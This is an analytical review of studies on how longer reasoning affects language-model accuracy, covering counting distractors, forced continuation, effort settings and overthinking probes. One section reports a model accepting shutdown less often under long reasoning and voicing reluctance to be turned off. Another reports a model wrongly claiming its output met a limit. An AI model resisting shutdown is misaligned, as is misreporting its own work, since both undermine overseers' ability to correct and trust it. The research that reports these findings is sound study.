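The best recent evidence on tasks that are hard to put into words comes from questions about images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a group of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants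 of a question.

Visual perception questions accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved accuracy far less on them than on questions about text and symbols. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from easy tasks that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the overall error rate is hard to generalise. But that selection doesn't obviously explain why reasoning helped so much less with pictures. *FlagEval Findings Report* had likewise found no notable gains on visual questions from longer reasoning in text.

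These newer results show smaller benefits, whereas Liu and colleagues found that reasoning made face matching worse. The newer results also don't require the explanation given for people. A model that has misread a picture may reason from the wrong facts. If it mistakes a steaming mug for a cold one, adding up the mugs again won't correct the count. It would have to examine the picture again, and generating more text doesn't guarantee that it will.

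## What happens to accuracy when a model is made to reason longer?

Researchers can make a model reason longer by asking for a certain length in the prompt, preventing the model from finishing, or raising the effort setting its developer provides. They have found declines in accuracy with all three methods, but also many cases where it rose or hardly changed.

### Asking for more reasoning

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. They tested nine reasoning models: three versions of Anthropic's Claude, three of OpenAI's o-series and three open models from China, including DeepSeek-R1.

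For Claude and the open models, the researchers specified a number of reasoning tokens, up to 16,384, and added the phrase "think", "think harder" or "ultrathink". The prompt also included the instruction "YOU MUST USE ALL OF YOUR THINKING TOKENS". To get answers without reasoning, they switched off Claude's thinking mode and began the open models' responses with an empty reasoning section. The o-series models had no such switch, so the researchers compared low, medium and high effort.

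The models wrote more when asked for more reasoning, but not in proportion, so Gema and colleagues compared accuracy with the number of tokens each model actually wrote. They counted a change in accuracy as a trend only if it exceeded 2 percentage points and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

This method changes the wording of the prompt as well as the length of the reasoning. The word "ultrathink" might lead a model to treat an easy question as hard. In another test, the researchers stated a token budget but told the models they didn't need to use all of it. The Claude models still did worse on the main counting task as the budget grew, so the instruction to use every token can't fully explain the decline.

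### Counting to two

In one counting question, the model has an apple and an orange, and a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a Navel. The model has to calculate how many fruits it has. The answer is 2, as it is for all 2,500 questions in the set. Each question includes one to five distracting statements like the riddle.

Claude Opus 4 got nearly 100% right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. The other two Claude models also became less accurate, but o3 stayed close to perfect, perhaps partly because it wrote less. Two of the open models did better with a short reasoning trace than with none, then levelled off. In a second set, where the distractors were snippets of Python code, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%, while o3 started lower and improved with more reasoning.

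Gema and colleagues read some of the traces to see what had gone wrong. The models typically began with the distracting details, considered the simple answer and then went back to the details, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. Take-the-best, by contrast, stops at the first fact that settles the choice, so it never reaches the less useful ones.

The kind of distraction mattered too. Remarks about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points, probably because they don't look like part of a calculation. The researchers also wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. In one, a room of people has a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and the model has to say how many rooms there are. Models often recognised the birthday paradox and tried to apply its solution. When the researchers added more distractors, o3 did better, apparently because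 the famous puzzle became harder to recognise.

### Predicting grades and solving logic puzzles

The next task is closer to the forecasts people make. Gema and colleagues asked the models to predict the grades, from 0 to 10, of 500 students in a public data set, using facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the actual grades.

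Opus 4's predictions followed study time fairly closely when it answered without reasoning. With longer reasoning, they depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, but one open model improved and several had no clear trend.

This resembles Kelly's baseball fans, who gave less weight to a team's record after predicting details of the game. Sleep and stress are plausible reasons for a good or bad grade, and a model that keeps looking for reasons will probably mention them. But the models had no data on how much each fact mattered. When the researchers added 8 or 16 examples of students with their grades, every model became more accurate, and the decline disappeared in all but o3-mini. The examples gave the models new information that corrected a poor guess about which facts to trust.

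The third task used 200 logic puzzles in which a solver uses clues to work out, for example, where the designer is in a row of people. The reasoning budgets were large enough, since even the largest puzzles take only about 6,400 tokens to solve without false starts. When the researchers asked for longer reasoning, the Claude models and o3-mini improved overall, although Opus 4 got worse at intermediate lengths before recovering. The other five models showed no consistent trend. When the researchers set no budget, each model's longer attempts at a puzzle were less accurate than its shorter ones, but that comparison alone can't show that the length caused the errors.

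### Questions about being shut down

Gema and colleagues also used 15 sets of questions about attitudes that might matter for safety. One set, called Survival Instinct, has 953 questions about whether the model would mind if people turned it off. In one question, the developers have built a better assistant and plan to unplug the current one, and the model can answer that it is or isn't okay with that.

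Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off in 60% of its answers without reasoning and 47% with the longest reasoning. OpenAI's o3 rose slightly, from 72% with the shortest reasoning to 76% with the longest, and DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 71% to 72%. When Sonnet 4 answered directly, it tended to deny having any feelings about being turned off. In longer traces, it often expressed reluctance to stop interacting with people and helping them, while questioning whether this preference was real or simulated.

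A change of 13 points over 953 questions is too large to be luck, but it is hard to generalise from because the researchers concentrated on this set for having the clearest pattern, and most other combinations of model and question set had no clear trend. The questions have no correct answer, so the shift isn't a loss of accuracy. It shows that a developer who tests a model's stated attitudes only with short reasoning may get different answers from those the model gives after long reasoning, though not that the model would act to avoid being shut down.

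### Ordinary arithmetic

The decline did not appear on standard tests. The researchers ran Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on four sets of school arithmetic problems, including one with irrelevant facts added, and accuracy hardly changed as reasoning grew longer. They also tried nine tasks on which larger models had previously done worse than smaller ones, and longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference.

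Gema and colleagues therefore built their own tasks to find a decline, and most of those tasks are artificial. Their results show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy, but they don't measure how often it does in normal use. On the arithmetic problems, the models wrote fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens, less than on the counting questions, so the test can't show what would happen if they reasoned for much longer.

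### Making a model continue

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made models keep reasoning after they would normally have stopped. A reasoning model normally writes a special marker to end its reasoning and then gives its answer. Each time a model was about to write this marker, the researchers inserted the word "Wait" instead and let the model continue.

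Ghosal and colleagues used GSM8K, one of the arithmetic tests on which Gema and colleagues had found no decline. A small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, normally wrote an average of 385 tokens per problem and got 82.2% right. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. The two findings are compatible because accuracy was still rising at the lengths Gema and colleagues observed. Ghosal and colleagues found the same rise and fall in two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and on two harder mathematics tests.

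This is strong evidence that the forced continuation caused the decline, because the problems and the model stayed the same. But by the end, the small model had written 41 times its normal length on problems it could usually solve in 385 tokens. Adding "Wait" also suggests that something is wrong, whether or not it is, which is similar to making the handball players look for alternatives to their first answer. A model that continues on its own when a problem is hard may benefit more from the extra steps.

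When the researchers split a budget of 16,000 tokens per problem across several separate attempts by the small model and took the most common answer, accuracy rose about 10 points above its normal level. Using the same budget for one long attempt lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

### Does variation between answers explain the decline?

Ghosal and colleagues argue that forced reasoning makes a model's answers more variable, and that this accounts for both the rise and the fall. They illustrate the idea with a simple model in which answers are points on a line and follow a bell curve. Answers near the right one earn the most credit, which also falls off as a bell curve. The average score is

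score = 1/√(2πV) × e^(−d²/(2V)), with V = s² + r²

where d is the distance between the average answer and the right one, s is the standard deviation of the answers, and r is the width of the curve that gives credit.

Suppose d is 3 and r is 1. If the answers vary little (s = 1), almost all of them miss and the score is 0.030. If they vary more (s = 2.8), some land near the right answer and the score rises to 0.081. If they vary a lot (s = 10), most land far away and the score falls to 0.038. The best value of V is d², so the best amount of variation grows as the average answer gets further from the right one. If the average answer is right, any increase in variation lowers the score.

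To test this on GSM8K, the researchers measured entropy, which is higher when a model's responses to the same problem vary more. It rose from 0.23 at the normal length to 2.79 at 6,136 tokens. They conclude that the early gain in accuracy was an illusion caused by randomness, not a sign of better reasoning.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. A mathematics answer is either right or wrong, so a rise from 82.2% to 87.3% means a user would get more right answers, whatever the cause. The bell-curve model predicts a gain only when answers center on the wrong place, but the tested model was already right on most problems. Forcing it to continue also changed entropy and accuracy together, so the experiment can't show that one caused the other. For example, a model that abandons a right answer for a different wrong one on each attempt would become more variable and less accurate. Greater variation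 describes the decline well but doesn't explain why the model gives up right answers.

### Higher effort in 2026

Effort settings are a better guide to normal use, because developers train models to work at different levels. According to Sun and colleagues, developers often do this by penalising long responses more heavily at lower settings. This encourages shorter responses at low effort, but doesn't guarantee that a model will do at least as well at high effort as at low effort on every task.

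Higher effort usually improved average accuracy in Sun and colleagues' tests. GPT-5.6-sol solved 55.3% of a set of competition mathematics problems with reasoning off, 96.7% at low effort and 99.7% at high. Results were less regular when models worked as agents on 89 command-line tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 75.3% with reasoning off, 57.3% at low effort and 75.3% again at xhigh. Kimi K3 solved 72 tasks at high effort and 65 at max, but with one run per task, that difference could easily be due to chance. Sun and colleagues also cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a separate project in which higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs.

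Two tests from November 2026 used pictures. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models seven images from inside a simulated device, such as a vehicle cabin with hanging pendulums. The models had to work out what someone outside had done to the device at each of six steps, and an answer counted only if all six were right. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) had 125 puzzles that a model solves by clicking and dragging on a screen, for example by moving a sofa around a corner. People solved 94.1% of them.

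| Test | Model | Lowest effort tested | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaveBench | GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.5% | 74.0% |
| CaveBench | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5% | 8.0% |
| TuringSpace | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.6% | 74.4% |
| TuringSpace | GPT-6 Sol | 28.8% | 52.8% |
| TuringSpace | GPT-6 Astra | 67.2% | 83.2% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash was also tested on TuringSpace, where it scored between 29.6% and 33.6% at every effort setting. It gained little or nothing from higher effort in either test, while the other models improved by 14 to 45 points.

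The model's drop on CaveBench, from 31 to 16 correct answers out of 200, would be unusual by chance, but it comes from a single comparison. In a separate run for the main ranking, the model scored 21.5%, so its score also depends on other settings or varies from run to run. Results for individual devices are even less certain, because each device had only ten questions. GPT-6.1 Sol improved from four to ten correct answers on the pendulums when it went from low to high effort, but fell from seven to five on a device that shows mechanical stress as colored patterns. Lin and colleagues suggest that higher effort makes a model attend to more details in the images, which it may then misread.

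Ding and colleagues looked for a similar problem in 293 failed attempts by three open models. Each failure came from one wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen. In 68% of the attempts, this belief appeared within the first two steps. The models questioned it in 89.4% of the attempts but gave it up in only 7.5%. They often defended it by describing details that weren't in the picture. However, the study left out attempts in which a model noticed its mistake and went on to solve the puzzle, so these figures make reasoning look worse at correcting errors than it is.

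TuringSpace also shows why comparing different models is a misleading way to judge whether longer reasoning hurts. When the researchers raised the effort setting of four models, three did much better. Yet among ten models at similar settings, those that wrote more tended to solve fewer puzzles (a correlation of −0.75). GPT-6 Astra, the best, used an average of 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved 32.0%.

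### When does the extra reasoning have something to work on?

Two other tests from 2026 suggest that the benefit depends on whether the model already has the information it needs. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) asks models to find a particular sequence of words in a long text. All the models tested did much worse with little or no reasoning, and GPT-5.4 kept improving as it wrote more reasoning. The text is in the model's input, and each extra reasoning step lets the model check more of it.

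*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 questions that require careful looking, such as counting objects in a picture. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning setting from none to xhigh increased its cost per question nearly a hundredfold, but its score rose only from 2.4% to 10.6%, or from two correct answers to nine. Claude Fable 5 did no better when its cost rose 31-fold. The models had plenty of steps but failed to get the right facts from the pictures.

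Longer reasoning can help on tasks with pictures, as the large gains on TuringSpace show. The model sees a new screenshot after each action, so it can check whether a move worked. At higher effort, it may also try more moves and see more screenshots, in which case some of the gain comes from extra information.

### Does higher effort lose tasks that lower effort solves?

On the command-line tasks, Sun and colleagues found that all eight models failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. GPT-5.6-sol, whose total fell from 76 solved tasks at high effort to 73 at xhigh, failed eight tasks at xhigh that it had solved at high.

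With only one run per setting, some reversals were bound to happen by chance. The researchers therefore also analysed published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks with four runs at each setting. They counted a task as lost only if at least one run succeeded at the lower setting and all four failed at the higher one. Every model still lost at least one task at every increase in effort. Between high and xhigh, Claude Sonnet 5 lost 12 tasks and gained 7.

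Even under this stricter rule, a task can count as lost or gained by chance. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on any run, whatever the effort. It will solve the task at least once in four runs 76% of the time and never 24% of the time, so the task will count as lost in 18% of comparisons and as gained in another 18%. For Sonnet 5, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would occur about 36% of the time if losses and gains were equally likely. Sun and colleagues conclude that the reversals occur at rates comparable to chance, so there is no good evidence here that higher effort makes a model worse at particular tasks.

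### Ranking stocks

Most of these tests have answers that a program can check at once. Share price forecasts are much noisier, and extra reasoning has not clearly improved them. *The Price of Thought* (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini models rank companies' shares for portfolios of ten shares to buy and ten to bet against. In nine comparisons over 241 dates, low reasoning effort never materially improved returns, after costs, over a baseline setting.

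In one version, which used masked news, extra reasoning lowered the DeepSeek model's returns, and it did so again when the researchers repeated the test. But returns did not fall steadily across the four levels of reasoning they tried. When they regenerated the model's rankings under the different news conditions, the effect of reasoning sometimes changed sign.

A real benefit could be hard to detect in such data. Suppose the difference in return between two portfolios varies from date to date with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Over 241 dates, the average difference would have a standard error of about 0.06 points. A true advantage of 0.1 points per date would add up to 24 points over the period, yet a conventional significance test would miss it more than half the time. The study gives investors no reason to pay for more reasoning, but it doesn't prove that reasoning is useless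 for ranking stocks.

### Raising effort only after a failure

Neither low nor high effort is best for every task, so a user might let the model choose. Sun and colleagues tested this by showing models a task description and asking them to pick the lowest effort setting that would be enough. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones.

A simple rule worked better:

1. Run the task at the lowest reasoning effort.
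2. Check the result with something other than the model, such as a program that tests the code.
3. If it passes, stop. If it fails, start again at the highest effort.

The researchers call this naïve laddering. They calculated its results from existing runs, counting the cost of both attempts whenever the first one failed. For every model and test, it solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort. The median saving was 25.3% on competition mathematics, 41.5% on science questions and 15.5% on software tasks. On the command-line tasks, it raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%, but for DeepSeek-V4-Flash it cost 88.3% more than always using the highest effort.

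The comparison favors the rule because the rule allows two attempts and the fixed setting allows only one. Sun and colleagues used the DeepSWE runs to measure how much of the benefit came from the second attempt. The table shows success rates and average costs per task when a model may try again after a failure.

| First attempt, then retry | GPT-5.6-sol | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 59.6% ($1.69) | 43.8% ($3.81) |
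| Low, then xhigh | 76.8% ($3.80) | 59.0% ($10.99) |
| Xhigh, then xhigh | 79.9% ($6.04) | 64.2% ($17.61) |

Retrying at higher effort was much better than retrying at low effort. Two attempts at xhigh solved slightly more tasks than starting at low and then raising the effort, but cost about 60% more. Starting at low saves money mainly by avoiding high effort on easy tasks.

Retrying after a failed check depends on the check being reliable. For the mathematics and science questions, the check was the answer key, which a real user wouldn't have. On a question with four options, random guessing improves from 25% to 44% accuracy if a wrong answer is followed by a second random guess. The model's own checking isn't a substitute for the answer key. Models checked their work more often at higher effort, both on tasks they solved and on tasks they failed, and sometimes they checked the wrong thing.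 In one task, GPT-5.6-sol reported at its highest effort that its output met a numerical limit, but the output exceeded that limit in the official test, while the low-effort run passed.

Programmers can often use this rule because they can run tests before accepting a change, but an investor who ranks stocks can't, because she learns whether the ranking was good only after trading on it.

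## Do long chains of reasoning cause errors or only accompany them?

Long reasoning and wrong answers often go together, in people as well as in language models, but that doesn't show that the reasoning caused the errors, because confusion can cause both. A student who can't see how to start an exam problem will spend longer on it than one who spots the method at once. She is also more likely to get it wrong, but handing in her first guess would not have helped her.

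### Why slow answers are often worse

Psychologists explain response times with evidence-accumulation models, in which a person gradually samples evidence and decides when it reaches a boundary (Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth, 2026, *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability*). Suppose someone is judging whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right. Each glance gives one point to one side, and she answers as soon as one side is three points ahead. A glance favors the correct side 80% of the time on clear displays and 55% of the time on faint ones.

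She gets 98% of the clear displays right, after an average of 4.8 glances, and 65% of the faint ones, after an average of 8.8. If half of the displays are faint, her right answers take 6.4 glances on average and her wrong answers take 8.6, because most of her mistakes are on faint displays. Yet looking longer helps her. If she waits for a lead of five points instead of three, she takes more than twice as many glances and her accuracy rises from 82% to 87%.

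In this simple model, right and wrong answers to the same kind of display take equally long on average, so using only displays of the same faintness would solve the problem. But *Sequential sampling without comparison to boundary through model-free reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that people's wrong answers tend to be slower even when the difficulty of the task stays the same, and *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat* finds that the simplest model fits neither people nor rats.

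Slower decisions can be less accurate even when the extra evidence doesn't mislead anyone. One possible explanation is that the strength of the evidence varies from trial to trial, for example because a person's attention wanders. In the simulations in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, this variation was enough to make accuracy fall steadily as response time increased. Another explanation is that people settle for weaker evidence as time passes. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) shows that whether early decisions are better or worse than late ones depends on how the amount of evidence a person requires changes over time.

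A language model's attempts at one question can differ in a similar way. The software picks tokens partly at random, so one attempt may begin with a good idea and another with a bad one. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but not for how well each attempt began.

### Short and long attempts at the same question

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on 90 mathematics competition problems and the 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question 20 times. For each question, the researchers compared the attempts with the shortest and longest chains of thought and an attempt picked at random.

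| Model | Math: shortest | Math: random | Math: longest | Science: shortest | Science: random | Science: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% | 69.1% | 65.1% | 57.6% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% | 64.7% | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| QwQ 32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% | 64.7% | 63.7% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 63.1% |

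The longest attempts were always the worst, by up to 34.5 points. The researchers excluded attempts that hit the 32,768-token limit, so unfinished attempts can't explain this. Hard questions still took more reasoning than easy ones. Nemotron averaged 5,700 tokens on the third of the math problems that were easiest for it and 16,600 on the hardest third. On the hardest third of the science questions, correct chains were no shorter than wrong ones for any of the four models.

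These gaps would appear even if extra reasoning always helped. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a question start well, finish after 5,000 tokens and are right 90% of the time. The other half start badly, finish after 15,000 tokens and are right 30% of the time. If the bad attempts had stopped at 5,000 tokens, only 10% would have been right. The short attempts are 60 points more accurate than the long ones, even though the extra 10,000 tokens raised the long ones' accuracy by 20 points. *Thinking Long, but Short* (Metel, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work that proposes this kind of explanation, in which sound reasoning leads directly to the answer and a model that starts badly reasons at length trying to recover.

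Hassid and colleagues also counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of approach. R1-Distill used them an average of 95 times per correct attempt at a math problem and 352 times per wrong one. Correct attempts usually had fewer of them even among attempts of similar length. But a model that is struggling with a problem will probably change its approach more often, so this doesn't show whether the changes or the difficulty came first.

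Their training experiment comes closer to testing cause and effect. They collected ten worked answers to each of 1,000 questions and trained three copies of a 32-billion-parameter model, one on the shortest answer to each question, one on the longest and one on a random answer. The copy trained on short answers scored 57.9% on the math problems, compared with 56.0% for the copy trained on long answers and 56.3% for the copy trained on random ones. These differences are less than two problems in 90. If the pattern in the table holds for the training answers, the short ones were also more likely to be correct, which may have helped the copy trained on them.

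The experiments on inverse scaling face a similar objection. Gema and colleagues compared accuracy with the number of tokens the models wrote, not the number requested. For the same requested number, a confused model may write more and also err more, so accuracy could fall as length increases across individual attempts even if length did no harm. Comparing average accuracy across different requested numbers avoids this problem, because each average covers the same questions, with the same risk of confusion. Forced continuation, which Ghosal and colleagues used, avoids it too.

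### Cutting a trace at every step

A truncation probe makes it possible to compare an attempt with itself. It works as follows:

1. Let the model reason about a question until it stops, and save the trace.
2. Divide the trace into steps, for example at line breaks.
3. Keep only the text up to the end of one step, add a phrase that ends the reasoning, and make the model answer.
4. Repeat this for every step, including a version with no reasoning at all.
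5. Check each answer against the answer key.

This records when the model could first answer correctly and whether it still could later. The question and the trace stay the same throughout, so differences in how well attempts start can't affect the comparison between earlier and later points.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, used this method to tell wasteful from harmful overthinking in a single trace. When the model gave the right answer at any earlier step, they count the overthinking as harmful if the final answer is wrong and as wasteful, or "verbose", if it is still right. To make the model answer early, they added the words "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the beginning of an answer box.

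Caldarella and colleagues tested five models that reason about pictures, on six sets of questions. The models could often answer correctly without reasoning, but on about 10% of questions, on average, they reached a right answer and then ended with a wrong one. The rate was higher for two language-only models. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3 scored 58.3%, and the researchers calculated that it would have scored 91.7% if it had stopped at its first correct answer.

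Stopping every trace at its first correct answer turns each case of harmful overthinking into a success. The potential gain therefore always equals the rate of such cases, which was 33.3% for Qwen3, and is not separate evidence of harm. Both figures depend on what counts as having reached the right answer.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) used a stricter method in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They collected 16 traces for each of 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming from each of six open models. They cut each trace about every 256 tokens and measured accuracy at each cut by having the model answer 16 times. They found the earliest cut with the highest accuracy in each trace.

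On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after that position, and accuracy was 9.03 percentage points lower at the end of the trace than at the best position. Reasoning still helped greatly overall, since the models averaged 36% without it and 72% with full traces. The share of tokens wasted was also largely unrelated to the loss in accuracy. On a set of school mathematics problems, 78.8% of tokens came after the best position, but accuracy dropped by only 1.8 points. On GPQA Diamond, 61.4% of tokens came after it, and accuracy dropped by 17.0 points.

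### How much of the harm is hindsight?

In both studies, researchers who already know the right answers look back over a trace and pick out a good moment. Some of these moments will be good only by luck. Suppose a model knows nothing about a four-option question and guesses at random at each of ten checkpoints, with the tenth guess as its final answer. At least one of the first nine guesses will be right 92% of the time (1 − 0.75⁹), and the last will be wrong 75% of the time. Under Caldarella and colleagues' definition, 69% of such traces would therefore count as harmful overthinking, even though the model had no knowledge to lose. Stopping at the first correct guess would appear to raise its accuracy from 25% to 94%.

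Sampling 16 answers at each position reduces the effect of chance but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly at each of 20 positions, so that additional reasoning changes nothing. The share of correct answers will still vary by chance from position to position, and the highest of the 20 shares will average about 82%. Compared with this maximum, accuracy at the end of the trace will appear to have dropped by about 22 points. That drop is larger than the one Guan and colleagues found on GPQA Diamond, where traces had roughly this many positions. The example exaggerates the problem for most real traces, because a model that has settled on an answer will give it nearly every time.

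Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be more common in multiple-choice questions, but they found harmful overthinking at a rate of 0.11 in those questions and 0.24 in questions where the model had to write its own answer. This is good evidence against pure guessing, but it doesn't rule out the model switching between two plausible answers, which can happen in either format. The two kinds of question may also have differed in difficulty, or in the number of steps at which the model could be right.

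When they repeated the probes with different random seeds and closing phrases, the first correct answer tended to come at similar points, which suggests it was not mostly luck. But many questions needed no reasoning, and if the model answered those correctly before any reasoning in every run, they could account for much of this agreement.

Guan and colleagues tested how their results depended on the number of answers at each position. The apparent drop was 11.07 points with 4 answers, 9.87 with 8, 9.34 with 12 and 9.03 with 16. The drop is almost exactly a linear function of one over the square root of the number of answers, as expected if sampling error caused the change. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of answers gives a drop of about 7 points, so random error in measuring accuracy probably accounts for only about 2 of the 9 points found with 16 answers.

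Even with perfect measurement, the remaining 7 points would not measure net harm. Suppose that halfway through every trace a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly. By the end it has settled on one answer, which is right in 60% of traces and wrong in 40%, so its average accuracy hasn't changed. But comparing the end of each trace with its best position gives a drop of 60 points for traces that ended wrong and no drop for those that ended right, an average of 24 points. This is like judging students' exam revisions by counting the right answers they spoiled and ignoring the larger number of wrong answers they corrected.

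Comparing the two studies shows how much the choice of measure matters. Caldarella and colleagues found that Qwen3 lost a right answer on a third of the AIME problems. Guan and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models on AIME problems from three years, and accuracy dropped by only 1.5 and 2.5 points. The models and settings weren't identical, but Caldarella and colleagues counted a right answer as lost even if it had appeared at only one step, and their traces averaged more than 370 steps.

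In the most useful check, Guan and colleagues also calculated the best results that different kinds of stopping rule could achieve with full knowledge of the outcomes. Full reasoning was 72.3% accurate on this measure.

| What the rule can choose | Highest accuracy | Share of the full token budget needed to match full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning or full reasoning, for each question | 73% | 71.4% |
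| One token limit for each question | 76% | 35.0% |
| A separate stopping point for each trace | 81% | 14.2% |

The last rule can benefit most from luck. A token limit for a whole question can benefit much less, because it applies to all 16 traces and its accuracy is an average over 256 answers. Even when the limit is chosen in hindsight, the gain over full reasoning is only about 4 points. This method could miss some harm, since one trace may go wrong after 2,000 tokens and another after 6,000. But the result suggests that reasoning too long on these tests lowered accuracy by an average closer to 4 points than to 9.

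Guan and colleagues also tracked whether accuracy rose or fell from each position to the next, which doesn't require picking the best moment. Early in a trace, rises were more common than falls. Later, most steps left accuracy unchanged, and in some stretches falls became more common than rises. Only long traces reach these late positions, so the falls could be typical of attempts that were already going badly. Still, they suggest that some traces get worse as they continue.

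### Answers that change in both directions

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tried to compare the answers that reasoning spoils with those it corrects. They gave two 32-billion-parameter models 60 AIME problems, with reasoning limits ranging from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model began to end its reasoning early, they added the word "Wait". One of the models, R1-32B, scored 37.8% at 2,000 tokens, 55.8% at 12,000 and 54.9% at 16,000. The drop between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens amounts to less than one of the 60 problems.

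Zhou and colleagues report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, changes from right to wrong outnumber changes from wrong to right, but this turning point is unreliable because their counts are inconsistent. They say they counted all the changes between each starting point and 16,000 tokens. The changes after 7,000 tokens should therefore include those after 12,000, yet they give 60 changes from right to wrong after 7,000 and 79 after 12,000. With 79 losses and 24 gains after 12,000 tokens, the model would also have lost a net 55 right answers when it had only about 33.

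Their reading of individual cases is more informative. In 54 of 80 randomly chosen cases where a right answer turned into a wrong one, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In one of these, it correctly counted 220 arrangements, decided that it might have counted some twice, and changed its answer to 198. In 16 other cases it tried a second method and made a mistake, and in the other 10 its writing had become repetitive or unfocused. So further reasoning does sometimes lead a model to abandon a right answer. But the sample includes only right answers that became wrong, so it can't show whether rechecking does more harm than good.

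Caldarella and colleagues studied causes on a larger scale by having another model classify 4,842 harmful traces. It attributed most of the errors to misreading a picture or to faulty logic, and few to arithmetic. For example, one model correctly counted six bricks, then decided that two were missing on the right and changed its answer to five. However, the researchers instructed the classifying model to "choose the best available category even when the drift is ambiguous", and gave it no category for an answer that had merely fluctuated. The results therefore show what kinds of mistake occur, but can't confirm that every case involved one.

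Zhou and colleagues also found that, among traces that grew long without forcing, those in which the model reconsidered its answer were less accurate. They take this as further evidence of overthinking. But the accuracy of unforced attempts fell from 71.9% for those under 4,000 tokens to 44.7% for those over 12,000, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model writes more when it is uncertain. Uncertainty would also explain why it reconsiders its answer.

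### What stopping early achieves

If further reasoning often turned right answers into wrong ones, stopping sooner should make models more accurate. Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping a model's reasoning once the model had given the same answer at several steps in a row. The table shows averages for the picture-reasoning models.

| Stop when the answer has not changed for | Average steps | Accuracy | Right answers lost |
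|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 17.2 | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| 5 steps | 8.9 | 64.3% | 18.4% |
| 2 steps | 5.1 | 63.2% | 14.1% |

Stopping early cut the reasoning by half or more, but it lowered accuracy and increased the rate of harmful overthinking. Some traces go from right to wrong and then back to right, and stopping in the middle prevents the recovery, so the rate can rise even though shorter traces have fewer chances to lose a right answer. Training a model to decide when to reason worked somewhat better. DualMind-VLM, which was trained this way, wrote about half as many steps as VL-Rethinker, which was trained to think more, and was nearly as accurate (66.3% compared with 66.6%). It lost a right answer on 8.6% of questions, compared with 11.1% for VL-Rethinker.

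Guan and colleagues tested one published method for each kind of stopping rule in their comparison, and all three fell short of what their kind of rule could achieve in hindsight. One of them, ThinkBrake, stops the reasoning when the model's next-token probabilities make ending it almost as likely as continuing. This signal can show that a model is ready to answer, but not that the answer is right. Zhou and colleagues report that a rule based on hesitant phrases, changes of answer and falling confidence used only 60% of the computation but lost a little accuracy, keeping 97% of the best.

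Choosing among several attempts has produced better results than cutting one short. Hassid and colleagues propose starting several attempts at once, stopping them all when the first three finish, and taking the most common answer among those three. On the math problems, this was more accurate than taking the most common answer after every attempt had finished, and up to 33% faster. For DeepSeek-R1, the accuracy gain was about 4 points at an average of 100,000 tokens per question. The method works even if long reasoning only accompanies errors and doesn't cause them, because it replaces long attempts with ones that went well from the start.

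### Changing what the model can reread

A bad idea early in a trace can affect everything the model writes after it. To try to limit this, Metel and colleagues made two small models continue with the word "Wait", as Ghosal and colleagues had done, but let them see only the question, their first round of thought and the shortest of the later rounds. Without this restriction, accuracy on five reasoning tasks tended to fall as the number of rounds grew, but with it accuracy was higher and stayed stable over a wide range of rounds.

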